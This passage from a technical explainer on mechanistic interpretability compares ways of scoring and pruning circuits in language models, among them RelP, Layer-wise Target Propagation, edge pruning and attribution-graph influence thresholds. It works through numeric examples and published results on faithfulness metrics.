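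They then scored the edges between the 1,000 top neurons. An edge can represent a neuron's total effect on a later one, including effects through other neurons, or only its direct effect. They isolated the direct effect by blocking the gradient at every MLP layer between the two neurons. Circuits built from direct effects did best, reaching over 80% faithfulness with about a tenth of the candidate edges.

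Freezing attention did little harm here, perhaps because the test circuits contained only MLP neurons and the model could still compute its own attention weights during the evaluation. Subject-verb agreement may also depend mostly on copying the subject's number to the verb, which happens through the value path.

In a case study, Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. RelP picked out 257 neurons, from which they chose 23 by hand and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer in the expected way for five of the six groups. Across 50 such questions, rescaling just one "say a capital" neuron changed the answer from the capital to the state in most cases. Because the 23 neurons were chosen by hand, the case study shows that RelP can find useful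 neurons but gives little evidence about how many of the other 234 matter.

### Carrying the target backward

Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP), from March 2026, needs no second prompt. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, start with the unembedding vector of the target token, the direction in the residual stream that raises its logit. They then work out, layer by layer, which direction earlier in the model has the same effect:

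$$t_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} = t^{(l+1)} + g_{\text{MLP}}\big(t^{(l+1)}\big), \qquad t^{(l)} = t_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} + g_{\text{att}}\big(t_{\text{mid}}^{(l)}\big)$$

The first term in each equation is the residual connection, which passes the target back unchanged. The second is the path through the layer, which becomes linear when parts of the layer are frozen. A component that writes a vector $c$ into the residual stream gets the score $c \cdot t$, where $t$ is the target at that depth. The target is thus a modified gradient, much like RelP's coefficient, and LTP multiplies it by the activation itself.

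Inside an attention head, the target travels back along three paths:

$$g_{\text{head}} = \mu_Q\, g_Q + \mu_K\, g_K + \mu_V\, g_V, \qquad \mu_Q + \mu_K + \mu_V = 1$$

The value path treats the attention weights as fixed, while the query and key paths go through the softmax with the rule from AttnLRP. Three other weights, which sum to one, divide the target among the paths. By default, values get 0.5 and queries and keys get 0.25 each. In a gated MLP, two weights that also sum to one divide the target between the two factors, with a default of 0.5 each.

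These defaults are the shares that AttnLRP produces by applying the halving rule twice in a head and once in a gated MLP. What LTP adds is the freedom to change them. Let $p$ be the value path's weight, with queries and keys sharing the rest equally. In the earlier two-position example, where the output is 8.81, the scores are:

| Value weight $p$ | The 10 | The query | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weights frozen) | 8.81 | 0 | 8.81 |
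| 0.5 (default) | 4.93 | 0.52 | 5.45 |
| 0.2 | 2.60 | 0.84 | 3.44 |
| 0 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 2.10 |

The total shrinks as more of the target goes through the softmax, whose constant term absorbs part of it. Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge that this breaks conservation and describe the loss as small, about 2.3% per layer. But over the 32 layers of a model like Llama-3.1-8B, such losses add up to about 74%. This is close to the gap of 0.73 they measured at the input, where 0 would mean the scores account for the whole logit. Gradient times input had a gap of 1.01, as we would expect if its scores sum to roughly zero after the final normalisation.

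### LTP on Llama-3.1-8B

Jantsch and colleagues tested the scores in two ways. They set the highest-scoring tokens to zero, which should destroy the prediction, and they kept only those tokens, which should preserve it. They then subtracted the area under the first test's curve from the area under the second's, so higher numbers are better.

| Method | Known facts | Questions on a passage | Film reviews |
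|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gradient times input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Attention weights, last layer | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
| Attention weights, average | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

LTP performs best on all three datasets. Its lead is small when the answer is in a passage and large on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words. The comparison omits AttnLRP, the method LTP most resembles.

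The same test on attention heads and MLP neurons gave LTP a score of 123.5 on factual prompts, against 81.4 for attribution patching. These scores can exceed 100 for the same reason that CPR can exceed 1. On the indirect-object task, LTP scored 86.9 and attribution patching 84.4, but ranking heads by the size of their activations scored 92.9. Jantsch and colleagues note that LTP recovered the answer with fewer components. They suspect that it fell behind as more components were included because it explains a single logit and overlooks components that help by suppressing rival answers.

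LTP took 129 seconds on the passage questions, compared with 5,371 for exact patching. LTP's running time doesn't grow with the number of components. The same is true of attribution patching and RelP, which the timing comparison did not include.

### Sensitivity to the weights

Conservation does not determine the mixing weights, so Jantsch and colleagues varied the weight on content (the values in attention and the ungated factor in the MLP). The scores below are for Llama-3.1-8B and use the same measure as before.

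| Test and weights varied | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components, indirect object: attention and MLP | 84 | 113 | 88 | 30 |
| Components, indirect object: attention only | 54 | 61 | 88 | 29 |
| Components, indirect object: MLP only | 144 | 149 | 88 | 45 |
| Tokens, film reviews: attention and MLP | 7 | 25 | 38 | 27 |
| Tokens, film reviews: attention only | 7 | 27 | 38 | 28 |
| Tokens, film reviews: MLP only | 32 | 38 | 38 | 26 |

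An equal split is a sound choice for ranking tokens but far from the best for finding components, where moving most of the MLP's weight to the gate raises the score from 88 to about 150. Jantsch and colleagues keep the equal split as a default for all tasks and leave task-specific weights to later work. Tuning the weights would require an independent measure of success for each new task, which researchers often lack.

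The rows that vary only attention are also a direct test of freezing. A value weight of 1 is the frozen rule, and it lowers the score for indirect-object components from 88 to 29. This is the best evidence so far that a backward pass should include queries and keys when a task depends on heads influencing other heads.

### What agreement with patching proves

Jantsch and colleagues also compared LTP with exact patching on all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B. The Pearson correlation was 0.80, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same. The correlation between the two full rankings was only 0.39. Roughly 900 heads had almost no effect, and their order was mostly noise. A Pearson correlation depends heavily on the few largest effects and ignores scale, so estimates that were all three times too large would still score 1. The correlations for RelP have the same limits, so they show that it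 finds the components with large effects, but not that its estimates are the right size.

Exact patching of single components is an imperfect standard because it misses backup heads, and an estimate that matched it perfectly would miss them too. GIM, for instance, predicts single patches poorly yet finds good circuits. Arora and colleagues report that RelP performed best among attribution methods on MIB, which tests components jointly. That result is stronger evidence for using RelP to find circuits than any correlation with single patches.

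The two kinds of test gave different results for GPT-2 Large. Attribution patching's estimates did not correlate with the true effects of the model's MLP outputs on the indirect-object task. But when Jantsch and colleagues ranked the same model's heads and neurons and removed or kept them in groups, attribution patching scored 142 on that task and LTP scored 112. The tests used different units and prompts, so neither result refutes the other.

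Two methods can also disagree about the circuit even when both pass causal tests. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared integrated gradients with RelP (with attention frozen) on six tasks and five models. The correlation between the two methods' rankings of heads and MLP layers averaged 0.36, and their circuits for the same task had a Jaccard overlap (shared components divided by all components in either circuit) of 0.23. Integrated gradients' circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. Still, on most tasks, removing a circuit did more damage than removing random components of the same number and kind.

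The two methods in that comparison differ in more than their rules. Li and Subramani computed RelP's coefficients on the altered prompt alone, while integrated gradients averaged over the path between the two prompts.

Researchers can rely less on the scores by using them only to choose candidates for causal testing. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) does this for MLP neurons in Pythia-1B. All 18 neurons in the final circuit were among the top 35 under both RelP and integrated gradients, and the two methods shared 44 of their top 50. This agreement is much closer than Li and Subramani found, perhaps because it concerns one kind of component on one task. But it doesn't show that the screening found every important neuron, since neurons that both methods ranked low were never tested causally. The screening also blocked the gradient at other MLP layers, which made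 it more likely to miss neurons that act through later MLP layers.

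## Thresholds applied edge by edge

Attribution scores every edge of the model, and GPT-2 small has more than 32,000 edges between its heads and MLP layers. The simplest rule for deciding which edges belong to the circuit compares each score with a fixed threshold.

### Tracing down from the top

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, apply a threshold while they build the graph. Its nodes are states of the residual stream, one for each token position before and after every attention and MLP layer. The algorithm works downwards:

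1. Start from a single node, the residual stream after the last layer at the position that predicts the next token.
2. Write the node's vector as a sum of the vectors that enter it. After an MLP layer there are two, the old stream and the layer's output. After an attention layer there is the old stream plus one vector for each head and source position, with attention weights and normalisation scales frozen.
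3. Compute the importance of each vector, and keep the edges whose importance exceeds a threshold $\tau$.
4. Repeat from the nodes at the lower ends of the kept edges until the trace reaches the embeddings.

Importance measures how close each vector is to the sum. For $y = z_1 + \dots + z_m$,

$$\text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\big(\|y\|_1 - \|z_j - y\|_1,\; 0\big), \qquad \text{importance}(z_j, y) = \frac{\text{proximity}(z_j, y)}{\sum_k \text{proximity}(z_k, y)},$$

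where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. The importances at a node sum to one and are never negative. A vector that points against the sum gets zero, so the graph leaves out components that oppose the rest. If 10 and −9 add up to 1, both are too far from 1 to count, and the formula divides zero by zero.

This procedure measures contributions to a representation, not to a logit. Suppose the final stream is (50, 1), one component wrote (50, 0) and another wrote (0, 1). Their importances are 0.98 and 0.02, so a threshold of 0.03 removes the second component. If the chosen token's unembedding vector is nonzero only in the second entry, the removed component supplied the whole logit. The graph is also the same for every choice of token, so on the indirect-object task it can't separate support for "Mary" from support for "John".

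On that task in GPT-2 small, with $\tau = 0.03$, Ferrando and Voita counted how often each head appeared in the graphs. Most of the frequent heads belonged to the published circuit, but some heads outside it appeared in nearly every graph. These heads disappeared when the researchers subtracted the frequencies for similar prompts with three different names, which suggests that the heads are not specific to this task.

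The result of the subtraction depends on the comparison prompts. In another task, the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1743 to 17" with a number above 43. When the comparison prompts had years ending in 01, the same heads were important in both sets, because the model still has to rule out 00. When the years ended in 00, the heads that compare numbers became less important. Ferrando and Voita take this as evidence that patching is fragile, but their subtraction is just as sensitive to the choice of comparison prompts.

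Information Flow Routes needs one forward pass and no second prompt. It took 5 seconds for 50 examples, while ACDC took 8 minutes. Attribution patching is also much faster than ACDC, so speed alone is not a reason to prefer Information Flow Routes to attribution patching.

### Two failures of a local cut-off

Suppose one edge into a node has an importance of 0.2 and forty others have 0.02 each. A threshold of 0.03 keeps the single edge and discards 80% of the input. Ferrando and Voita rescale the surviving attention edges to sum to one, so the remaining edge would then appear to supply all of the input. No threshold keeps a share between 20% and 100%, because the forty weaker edges are either all kept or all discarded.

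Attention layers are especially prone to this failure. At the hundredth token, an attention layer in GPT-2 small has 1,201 incoming vectors with an average importance of 0.0008, and at most 33 of them can exceed 0.03. A head that spreads its attention over many tokens can therefore drop out of the graph, and the same threshold becomes stricter as the prompt grows. An MLP layer contributes a single vector. Ferrando and Voita note that MLP layers generally get higher importance for this reason and that separate thresholds could be used for them, but they did not try this.

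A local threshold can also keep too much. In a chain of five edges, each with an importance of 0.1, a threshold of 0.05 keeps every edge, but the far end of the chain contributes only $0.1^5 = 0.00001$ of the target. The same threshold removes an edge with an importance of 0.04 that leads directly into the target, even though it contributes 4,000 times as much.

Multiplying importances along each path and cutting the paths with small products would not solve the problem either. If every node had ten inputs of importance 0.1, there would be 100,000 five-edge paths, each with a product of 0.00001. A threshold above that value would cut them all, even though together they account for the whole target.

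### Ranking all edges at once

Edge attribution patching avoids the problem with chains because it scores every edge by its estimated effect on the same target. But the top-scoring edges don't necessarily connect the input to the output.

Suppose component A passes a score of 5 to the output, and its edge from the input scores 4. Component B passes only 3 to the output, but its edge from the input scores 9, because another input to B partly cancels it. With room for two edges, the result depends on the selection method:

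| Selection | Edges kept | Total score | Connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top two | Input to B, A to output | 14 | No |
| Greedy from the output | A to output, input to A | 9 | Yes |
| Best connected pair | B to output, input to B | 12 | Yes |

The top two edges have the highest total score but do not connect the input to the output. A greedy algorithm starts at the output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge into a component it has already selected. It misses the high-scoring edge into B because it would first have to add the weaker edge out of B.

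Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, replaced the greedy algorithm with integer linear programming, which maximises the total score for a given number of edges. Its constraints require every selected component to have at least one selected incoming edge and one selected outgoing edge. On the benchmark's validation data, this change alone improved CPR in two of six model-task combinations and CMD in three.

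The programme's circuits had much higher total scores than the greedy algorithm's but were hardly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the attribution scores don't match the edges' true importance well enough for better selection to improve faithfulness much. Summing the scores is also valid only if the effects of separate edges add up, which they don't when backup heads or saturated attention are involved.

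### Positive, negative and unstable scores

The ranking also has to handle negative scores. If three edges score 6, −5 and 2 and their effects add up, the full model's output is 3. When the circuit can keep only two edges, ranking by signed score keeps 6 and 2, which exaggerates the behaviour with an output of 8. Ranking by absolute score keeps 6 and −5, which loses most of the behaviour with an output of 1.

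Nikankin and colleagues tried a compromise for CMD, which measures how closely the circuit matches the full model. They chose a set fraction of the circuit's edges by highest positive score and the rest by absolute value. On validation data, this improved CMD in three of the six combinations, and it lowered CMD from 0.041 to 0.022 for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. The best fraction differed between models and tasks, so it must also be tuned.

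Some edges' scores change sign depending on which prompts are sampled. Nikankin and colleagues used integrated gradients to recompute the scores on ten samples of prompts from the same task. In GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, 9.1% of edges with a non-negligible average score had positive scores in some samples and negative scores in others. In Qwen-2.5 0.5B on multiple-choice questions, the figure was 6.5%.

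To filter out such edges, they drew $n$ samples with replacement from the training prompts and computed an interval for each edge,

$$\mu_e \pm 1.96 \, \frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ are the mean and standard deviation of its score across the samples. They kept the edge only if the whole interval lay beyond a threshold on one side of zero. The filter is more lenient than it looks. The standard deviation across such samples already estimates the uncertainty of the average score, so dividing it by $\sqrt{10}$ makes the interval about three times too narrow.

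Even so, the filter raised CPR in all six combinations. It made CMD worse in four, including Qwen on the indirect-object task, where CMD rose from 0.025 to 0.285. This may be because discarded edges can't return in larger circuits, so those circuits never quite match the full model.

### Learning which edges to keep

Instead of scoring edges separately, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, train a mask for all of them together. Each edge from component $j$ to component $i$ gets a number $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1, and the input to component $i$ becomes

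$$x_i = \sum_j \big( z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde{y}_j \big),$$

where $y_j$ is the output of component $j$ on the original prompt and $\tilde{y}_j$ its output on an altered one. The model's weights stay fixed. Training adjusts the masks to minimise the divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's, with a penalty that pushes the circuit towards a target size. At the end, masks above a cut-off such as 0.5 become 1 and the rest become 0.

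Thresholding the masks at the end matters less than thresholding attribution scores, because training encourages masks to settle at exactly 0 or 1. The number of edges kept still depends on the target size the researchers choose. Unlike with attribution scores, the value of each edge depends on which others remain, so the method can keep two components that only work together.

Bhaskar and colleagues compared the methods on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, with circuits containing about 3.4% of the edges. They measured divergence on separate test prompts, where lower is better:

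| Method | Divergence, 200 training prompts | Time | Divergence, 100,000 training prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 s | – | – |
| Edge attribution patching | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.78 | 12,260 s |
| Learned masks | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 0.20 | 3,042 s |

More prompts improved the masks but did not help edge attribution patching. The comparison used plain gradients, so it doesn't show how the masks would compare with integrated gradients or GIM. On two simpler tasks, one of them a single-template version of the indirect-object task, the methods differed much less. Mueller and colleagues found that attribution and learned masks were the two best ways to find circuits on their benchmark.

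Learned masks also work on larger models. CodeLlama-13B has 3.87 million edges, and Bhaskar and colleagues found a circuit of 1,041 edges that evaluates logical expressions with 79% accuracy, compared with 82% for the full model. The circuit and the model gave the same answer on only 90% of the expressions, so some of their mistakes differ despite the similar accuracy. The work took 32 high-end GPUs. Bhaskar and colleagues also warn that a circuit can match a model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent how the model computes them. This risk is serious for learned masks because they are trained directly to match the model's outputs.

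*Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation by making a loose first cut with edge attribution patching, then training masks only on the edges that remain. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, this took 1,579 seconds instead of 2,921, with almost the same divergence (0.188 and 0.190). At the final circuit size of about 6% of the edges, the combined method kept some S-Inhibition Heads that attribution alone lost.

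The first cut can remove an important edge, such as one into a saturated query or key, and the mask training can't restore it. Gu and colleagues therefore set the first threshold very low, but they did not tune it and tested only one task on one model.

### Consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani tested whether thresholded circuits stay the same across prompts and differ across tasks. They scored heads and MLP layers on 1,000 prompts per task and kept the top 10% for each prompt. A task's circuit consisted of the components kept for at least half of its prompts. They repeated the procedure with individual MLP neurons.

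Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. The specificity gap is the accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit minus the average accuracy lost by removing the circuits of the other tasks.

| Units and scoring method | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers, integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP layers, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
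| Neurons, integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP layers were consistent across prompts, but removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. Neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks, but few neurons recurred from prompt to prompt. Autoencoder features behaved like neurons in the one model that Li and Subramani tested.

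The thresholds explain part of this result. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, counting attention heads and MLP layers, so keeping 10% of them leaves 23. With integrated gradients, more than 90% of the components in the Gemma circuits were MLP layers. The model has only 26 MLP layers, and any two sets of 23 share at least 20, so even circuits for unrelated tasks must overlap heavily. As in Information Flow Routes, MLP layers outrank individual heads partly because each MLP layer is scored as a single component, while attention layers are divided into heads.

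But forced overlap isn't the whole explanation. Li and Subramani also removed only the components in one task's circuit that were not in another's. For most tasks, this damaged the other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. Addition was the exception, losing 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost 25%.

The result for neurons also depends on the consensus threshold. Neuron reuse was already low when a neuron had to appear in half of the prompt circuits, and almost zero when it had to appear in 85% of them. A researcher using the 85% threshold would find almost no neuron circuit, even though removing the neurons that passed the 50% threshold clearly damaged most tasks.

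### How faithful is faithful enough?

Researchers can set the threshold by faithfulness, adding edges until the circuit recovers, say, 90% of the model's behaviour. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) shows how much the choice of percentage matters. Elimadi further trained two copies of GPT-2 small on the same text, one with ordinary training and the other with adversarial training, which also taught it to resist small disturbances of its token embeddings. Both copies still solved more than 99% of indirect-object prompts.

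Elimadi ranked the edges by the absolute value of their integrated-gradients scores and tested circuits of 16 sizes. The table gives the first size that reached each level of faithfulness:

| Training | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Adversarial | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The ordinary model has the smaller circuit at 70%, but at 95% its circuit needs eight times as many edges as the adversarially trained model's, about half of all the edges in the ordinary model. The advantage of adversarial training at 90% and 95% also appeared in the other adversarially trained models and on a second body of text, though only for this task and this small architecture.

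The size of the gap also depends on whether circuits must stay above 95% faithfulness at every larger size tested, because faithfulness does not rise steadily as the circuit grows. In the adversarially trained model it was 0.97 with 2,000 edges, 0.92 with 4,000 and 0.98 with 8,000. Under that requirement, the comparison would be 8,000 edges against 16,000, and most of the gap would disappear. In both models, the smallest circuits did worse than patching every edge, with faithfulness as low as −1.08. Elimadi suspects that ranking by absolute value let in edges that oppose the answer.

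Averaging over all sizes, as CPR and CMD do, avoids having to pick a percentage but still requires choosing how to weight the sizes. Elimadi measured the area under the faithfulness curve on a logarithmic scale, which gives small circuits more weight, and the ordinary model scored 0.87 against 0.60 for the other. On a linear scale like the one CPR uses, the same measurements reverse the order, giving about 0.94 for the ordinary model and 0.96 for the other.

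### The test changes the score

Even for a fixed circuit, the faithfulness score depends on how researchers remove everything else. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the published indirect-object circuit, for which Wang and colleagues had reported 87%. They varied one detail of the test at a time:

| Change to the original test | Effect on the score |
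|---|---|
| Replace edges instead of whole components | Higher |
| Use activations from another prompt instead of averages | Lower |
| Replace activations at all token positions, not just those outside the circuit | Lower |
| Compute the averages from more prompts | Higher |
| Average the percentages of single prompts | Higher |

The published circuit consists of specific edges at specific positions, so the test that fits it best replaces only the edges outside it, at those positions. The median score in that test was well over 100%. Miller and colleagues note that such a result would have made the circuit less convincing and might have led Wang and colleagues to include different edges.

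The last row of the table is just arithmetic. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 89%, while averaging the separate percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 138%. Miller and colleagues also found that scores varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so a circuit can match the model on average while failing on many examples.

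The next test used a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known because a compiler generated its weights from a program. The model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its edges carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. The edge is therefore excluded from the circuit when its activation is replaced with its value from another prompt, which changes nothing, but included when the activation is replaced with zero, which destroys the position information.

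Earlier researchers judged three search algorithms against a circuit found by replacing activations with zeros, which they treated as the correct answer. The algorithms instead replaced activations with values from other prompts, and none fully recovered the circuit. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement for the reference circuit and the search, all three algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly.

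One recommendation is to choose the replacement activations to fit the question. In the indirect-object task, replacing activations with zeros removes the mechanism that decides a name should come next, so the circuit has to include that mechanism. Replacing them with averages over similar prompts leaves the mechanism intact and isolates the choice between the names. Requiring 90% faithfulness therefore means looking for a different circuit in each case.

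## Pruning by share of total influence

Ameisen and colleagues' attribution graphs can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, because around a hundred features are active at each token. To make a graph readable, they estimate each node's total influence on the output along all paths and keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the combined influence. With their default settings, this typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Because the estimate covers whole paths, a node at the far end of a long chain of weak edges ranks low, which a threshold applied to each edge separately can't achieve.

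### Influence along all paths

The calculation starts from the edge weights $E_{s \to t}$, which can be positive or negative. Ameisen and colleagues take absolute values and divide each one by the sum over all edges into the same target:

$$A_{ts} = \frac{|E_{s \to t}|}{\sum_r |E_{r \to t}|}$$

$A_{ts}$ is the share of $t$'s input that comes directly from $s$, and the shares of all inputs to a node sum to one. For a path with several edges, we multiply the shares along it. The matrix product $A^2$ does this for all paths of two edges, $A^3$ for all paths of three, and the influence matrix adds up every length:

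$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

$I$ is the identity matrix. The sum has an end because edges only run forward, so no path can be longer than the graph is deep. The influence of a node $s$ on the output is then its entry in the logit's row of $B$. If the graph contains several candidate tokens, Ameisen and colleagues average their rows, weighted by each token's probability $p_k$:

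$$\mathrm{infl}(s) = \sum_k p_k \, B_{ks}$$

A small graph with one logit, three features and two embeddings shows how this works. The logit takes 0.6 of its input from feature F1, 0.3 from F2 and 0.1 from F3. F1 takes all its input from the embedding E1. F2 takes half its input from F1 and half from the embedding E2. F3 takes all its input from E2.

| Node | Paths to the logit | Influence |
|---|---|---|
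| F1 | 0.6 directly, 0.5 × 0.3 through F2 | 0.75 |
| E1 | 1 × 0.75 through F1 | 0.75 |
| F2 | 0.3 directly | 0.30 |
| E2 | 0.5 × 0.3 through F2, 1 × 0.1 through F3 | 0.25 |
| F3 | 0.1 directly | 0.10 |

We can also read these numbers as probabilities in a random walk. The walk starts at the logit and at each node steps back to one of its inputs, with a probability equal to that input's share. A node's influence is the probability that the walk passes through it. The walk ends at E1 75% of the time and at E2 25% of the time.

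The five influences add up to 2.15, which is the average number of steps in the walk. This total counts each path once for every node it passes through, so keeping 80% of the influence doesn't mean keeping 80% of what produced the logit.

### The node cut and the edge cut

The algorithm sorts the nodes by influence and adds up their influences, starting with the largest. In the example, F1 and E1 together have 1.50 of the 2.15, or 70%, and adding F2 would bring the share to 84%. The published pseudocode keeps a node only if the running share, including that node, is at or below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, it keeps only F1 and E1. A rule that continues until it reaches 80% would keep F2 as well. Dropping F2 removes the second route to the logit in this example, though one node hardly matters in a graph with thousands.

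Pruning also removes E2, although a quarter of the logit's input originates there. The pseudocode ranks embeddings together with features and exempts no kind of node. It would also delete the logit, whose influence on itself is zero, so working code must exempt at least the logit. The pseudocode also multiplies $B$ by the token probabilities on the wrong side, which gives every node an influence of zero because no node takes input from a logit.

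*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source library that prunes graphs with the same algorithm and handles models of up to 14 billion parameters. Users choose both thresholds. The paper doesn't specify whether the library keeps every embedding regardless of its influence. In the example, keeping every embedding wouldn't alone show where the rest of the logit came from, because with F2 and F3 gone, E2 would have no path to the logit.

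After the node cut, the algorithm recomputes the shares among the surviving nodes and scores each edge by

$$\text{score}(s \to t) = A_{ts} \cdot \mathrm{infl}(t),$$

where a logit's own influence counts as its probability. This is the chance that the backward walk uses the edge. The algorithm keeps the highest-scoring edges until they make up 98% of the total score. The library's package page, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, lists 0.8 for nodes and 0.98 for edges as the defaults.

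Recomputing the shares hides what the node cut removed. If only F1 and E1 survive, F1's share of the logit's input rises from 0.6 to 1, and the edge scores no longer reflect F2 and F3.

### Completeness and replacement

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much a graph explains. Both scores count input from error nodes as unexplained. When a graph has been pruned, the removed nodes also count as errors.

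The replacement score is the combined influence of the embeddings. In terms of the backward walk, it is the chance of getting all the way back to the prompt without ending at an error node. The completeness score looks at one step at a time. It takes the share $u_t$ of each node's input that comes from error nodes and averages the explained remainder, with more weight on influential nodes:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_t \mathrm{infl}(t)\,(1 - u_t)}{\sum_t \mathrm{infl}(t)}$$

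The sum covers features and logits, and again uses a logit's probability as its influence. Suppose the only path into a logit runs back through three features and ends at an error node. Three of the path's four steps are explained, so completeness is 0.75. The replacement score is 0 because the path never reaches the prompt.

For the small graph, we can treat the removed nodes as errors and recompute the influences:

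| Nodes kept | Share of total influence | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, E1 | 70% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| F1, E1, F2 | 84% | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| F1, E1, F2, E2 | 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 |

With a nominal threshold of 80%, the pseudocode's version of this graph traces only 60% of the logit back to the prompt.

The replacement score falls faster than completeness as paths get longer, because small gaps at each step compound. If every node took a fifth of its input from error nodes, a path of two steps would reach the prompt 64% of the time and a path of four steps only 41%. Single-layer transcoders tend to produce longer paths than cross-layer ones, which probably explains much of the difference in their replacement scores. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which should continue with "telephone", completeness was 0.80 for cross-layer transcoders and 0.78 for single-layer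 ones, but their replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37.

Ameisen and colleagues also pruned one graph at four node thresholds. The graph was for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model should complete with "SG".

| Threshold | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 137 lowers completeness by only 0.04. The next cut removes 82 nodes and lowers it by 0.13, and the last removes 28 nodes and lowers it by 0.12. Completeness falls more per node removed with each cut, as expected if the ranking works, but the loss grows steadily, so there is no obvious place to stop. Some of what is missing at 0.95 may be transcoder error, which no threshold can recover.

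Ameisen and colleagues say their thresholds are arbitrary. They set them by hand, balancing the need to keep important paths against the need for a graph small enough to interpret. A researcher who wanted only the main route might choose 27 nodes, while one checking for a hidden second mechanism might want all 236.

### What the ranking hides

Taking absolute values makes inputs that cancel look important. Suppose a feature receives 10 from one input, −9 from another and 1 from a third, for a total of 2. Their shares are 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. The first two together contribute 1, the same as the third alone, but pruning is likely to remove only the third.

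Paths can also cancel. If the edge from F1 to F2 in the small graph were negative, F1 would raise the logit directly and lower it through F2. The signed paths would add up to 0.45, but F1's influence would still be 0.75.

Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative weights to zero as an alternative, which would remove inhibition from the ranking altogether. An example from image generation shows what that could lose. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, built attribution graphs for FLUX.1, a model that turns text into images, and found a feature that responds to the word "dog" and has many negative edges, including to features for cats. They tested it on prompts that asked for a dog:

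| Intervention | Images in which the dog became a cat |
|---|---|
| Invert the suppressing feature | 0 of 36 |
| Suppress the dog features | 1 of 36 |
| Both, at lower strengths | 36.1% |

The strengths differed between the conditions, so Mazur and colleagues treat this as evidence that the suppressing feature contributes, but don't claim to have isolated its effect. A ranking that ignored negative edges could easily have missed that feature.

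Pruning by share of total influence can also remove many small contributors together, as a local threshold can. This is a practical problem because transcoders often split one concept among several features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. Their larger transcoders had even narrower features. A concept with an influence of 0.2 would rank near the top as a single feature. If it were divided evenly among 20 features, each would have an influence of only 0.01, and pruning might remove them all. The researchers group related features by hand when they read a graph, after pruning has already ranked each feature separately.

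Inactive features never enter the ranking, because the graph contains only active ones. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for well-known names suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model makes up an answer, we need to know what kept the "can't answer" features off, but a standard graph omits them at every threshold. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the unknown "Michael Batkin" and looking at features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair. Researchers can add such features to a graph by hand, but only if they already suspect which ones matter.

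Pruning also can't restore what freezing the attention weights removed, so a feature that acts mainly by directing attention may rank too low to be kept. The two scores don't reflect this loss either, because they measure shares of the paths in the graph. The graph for the multiple-choice question about World War II could lack the crucial step and still have a completeness of 1.

The choice of target also affects the ranking. By default, the library of Hanna and colleagues starts from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if a smaller set already makes up 95% of the probability. A feature that raises the logits of all these tokens equally can therefore get a high influence. Users can avoid this by starting from the difference between two logits.

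### Ablation tests

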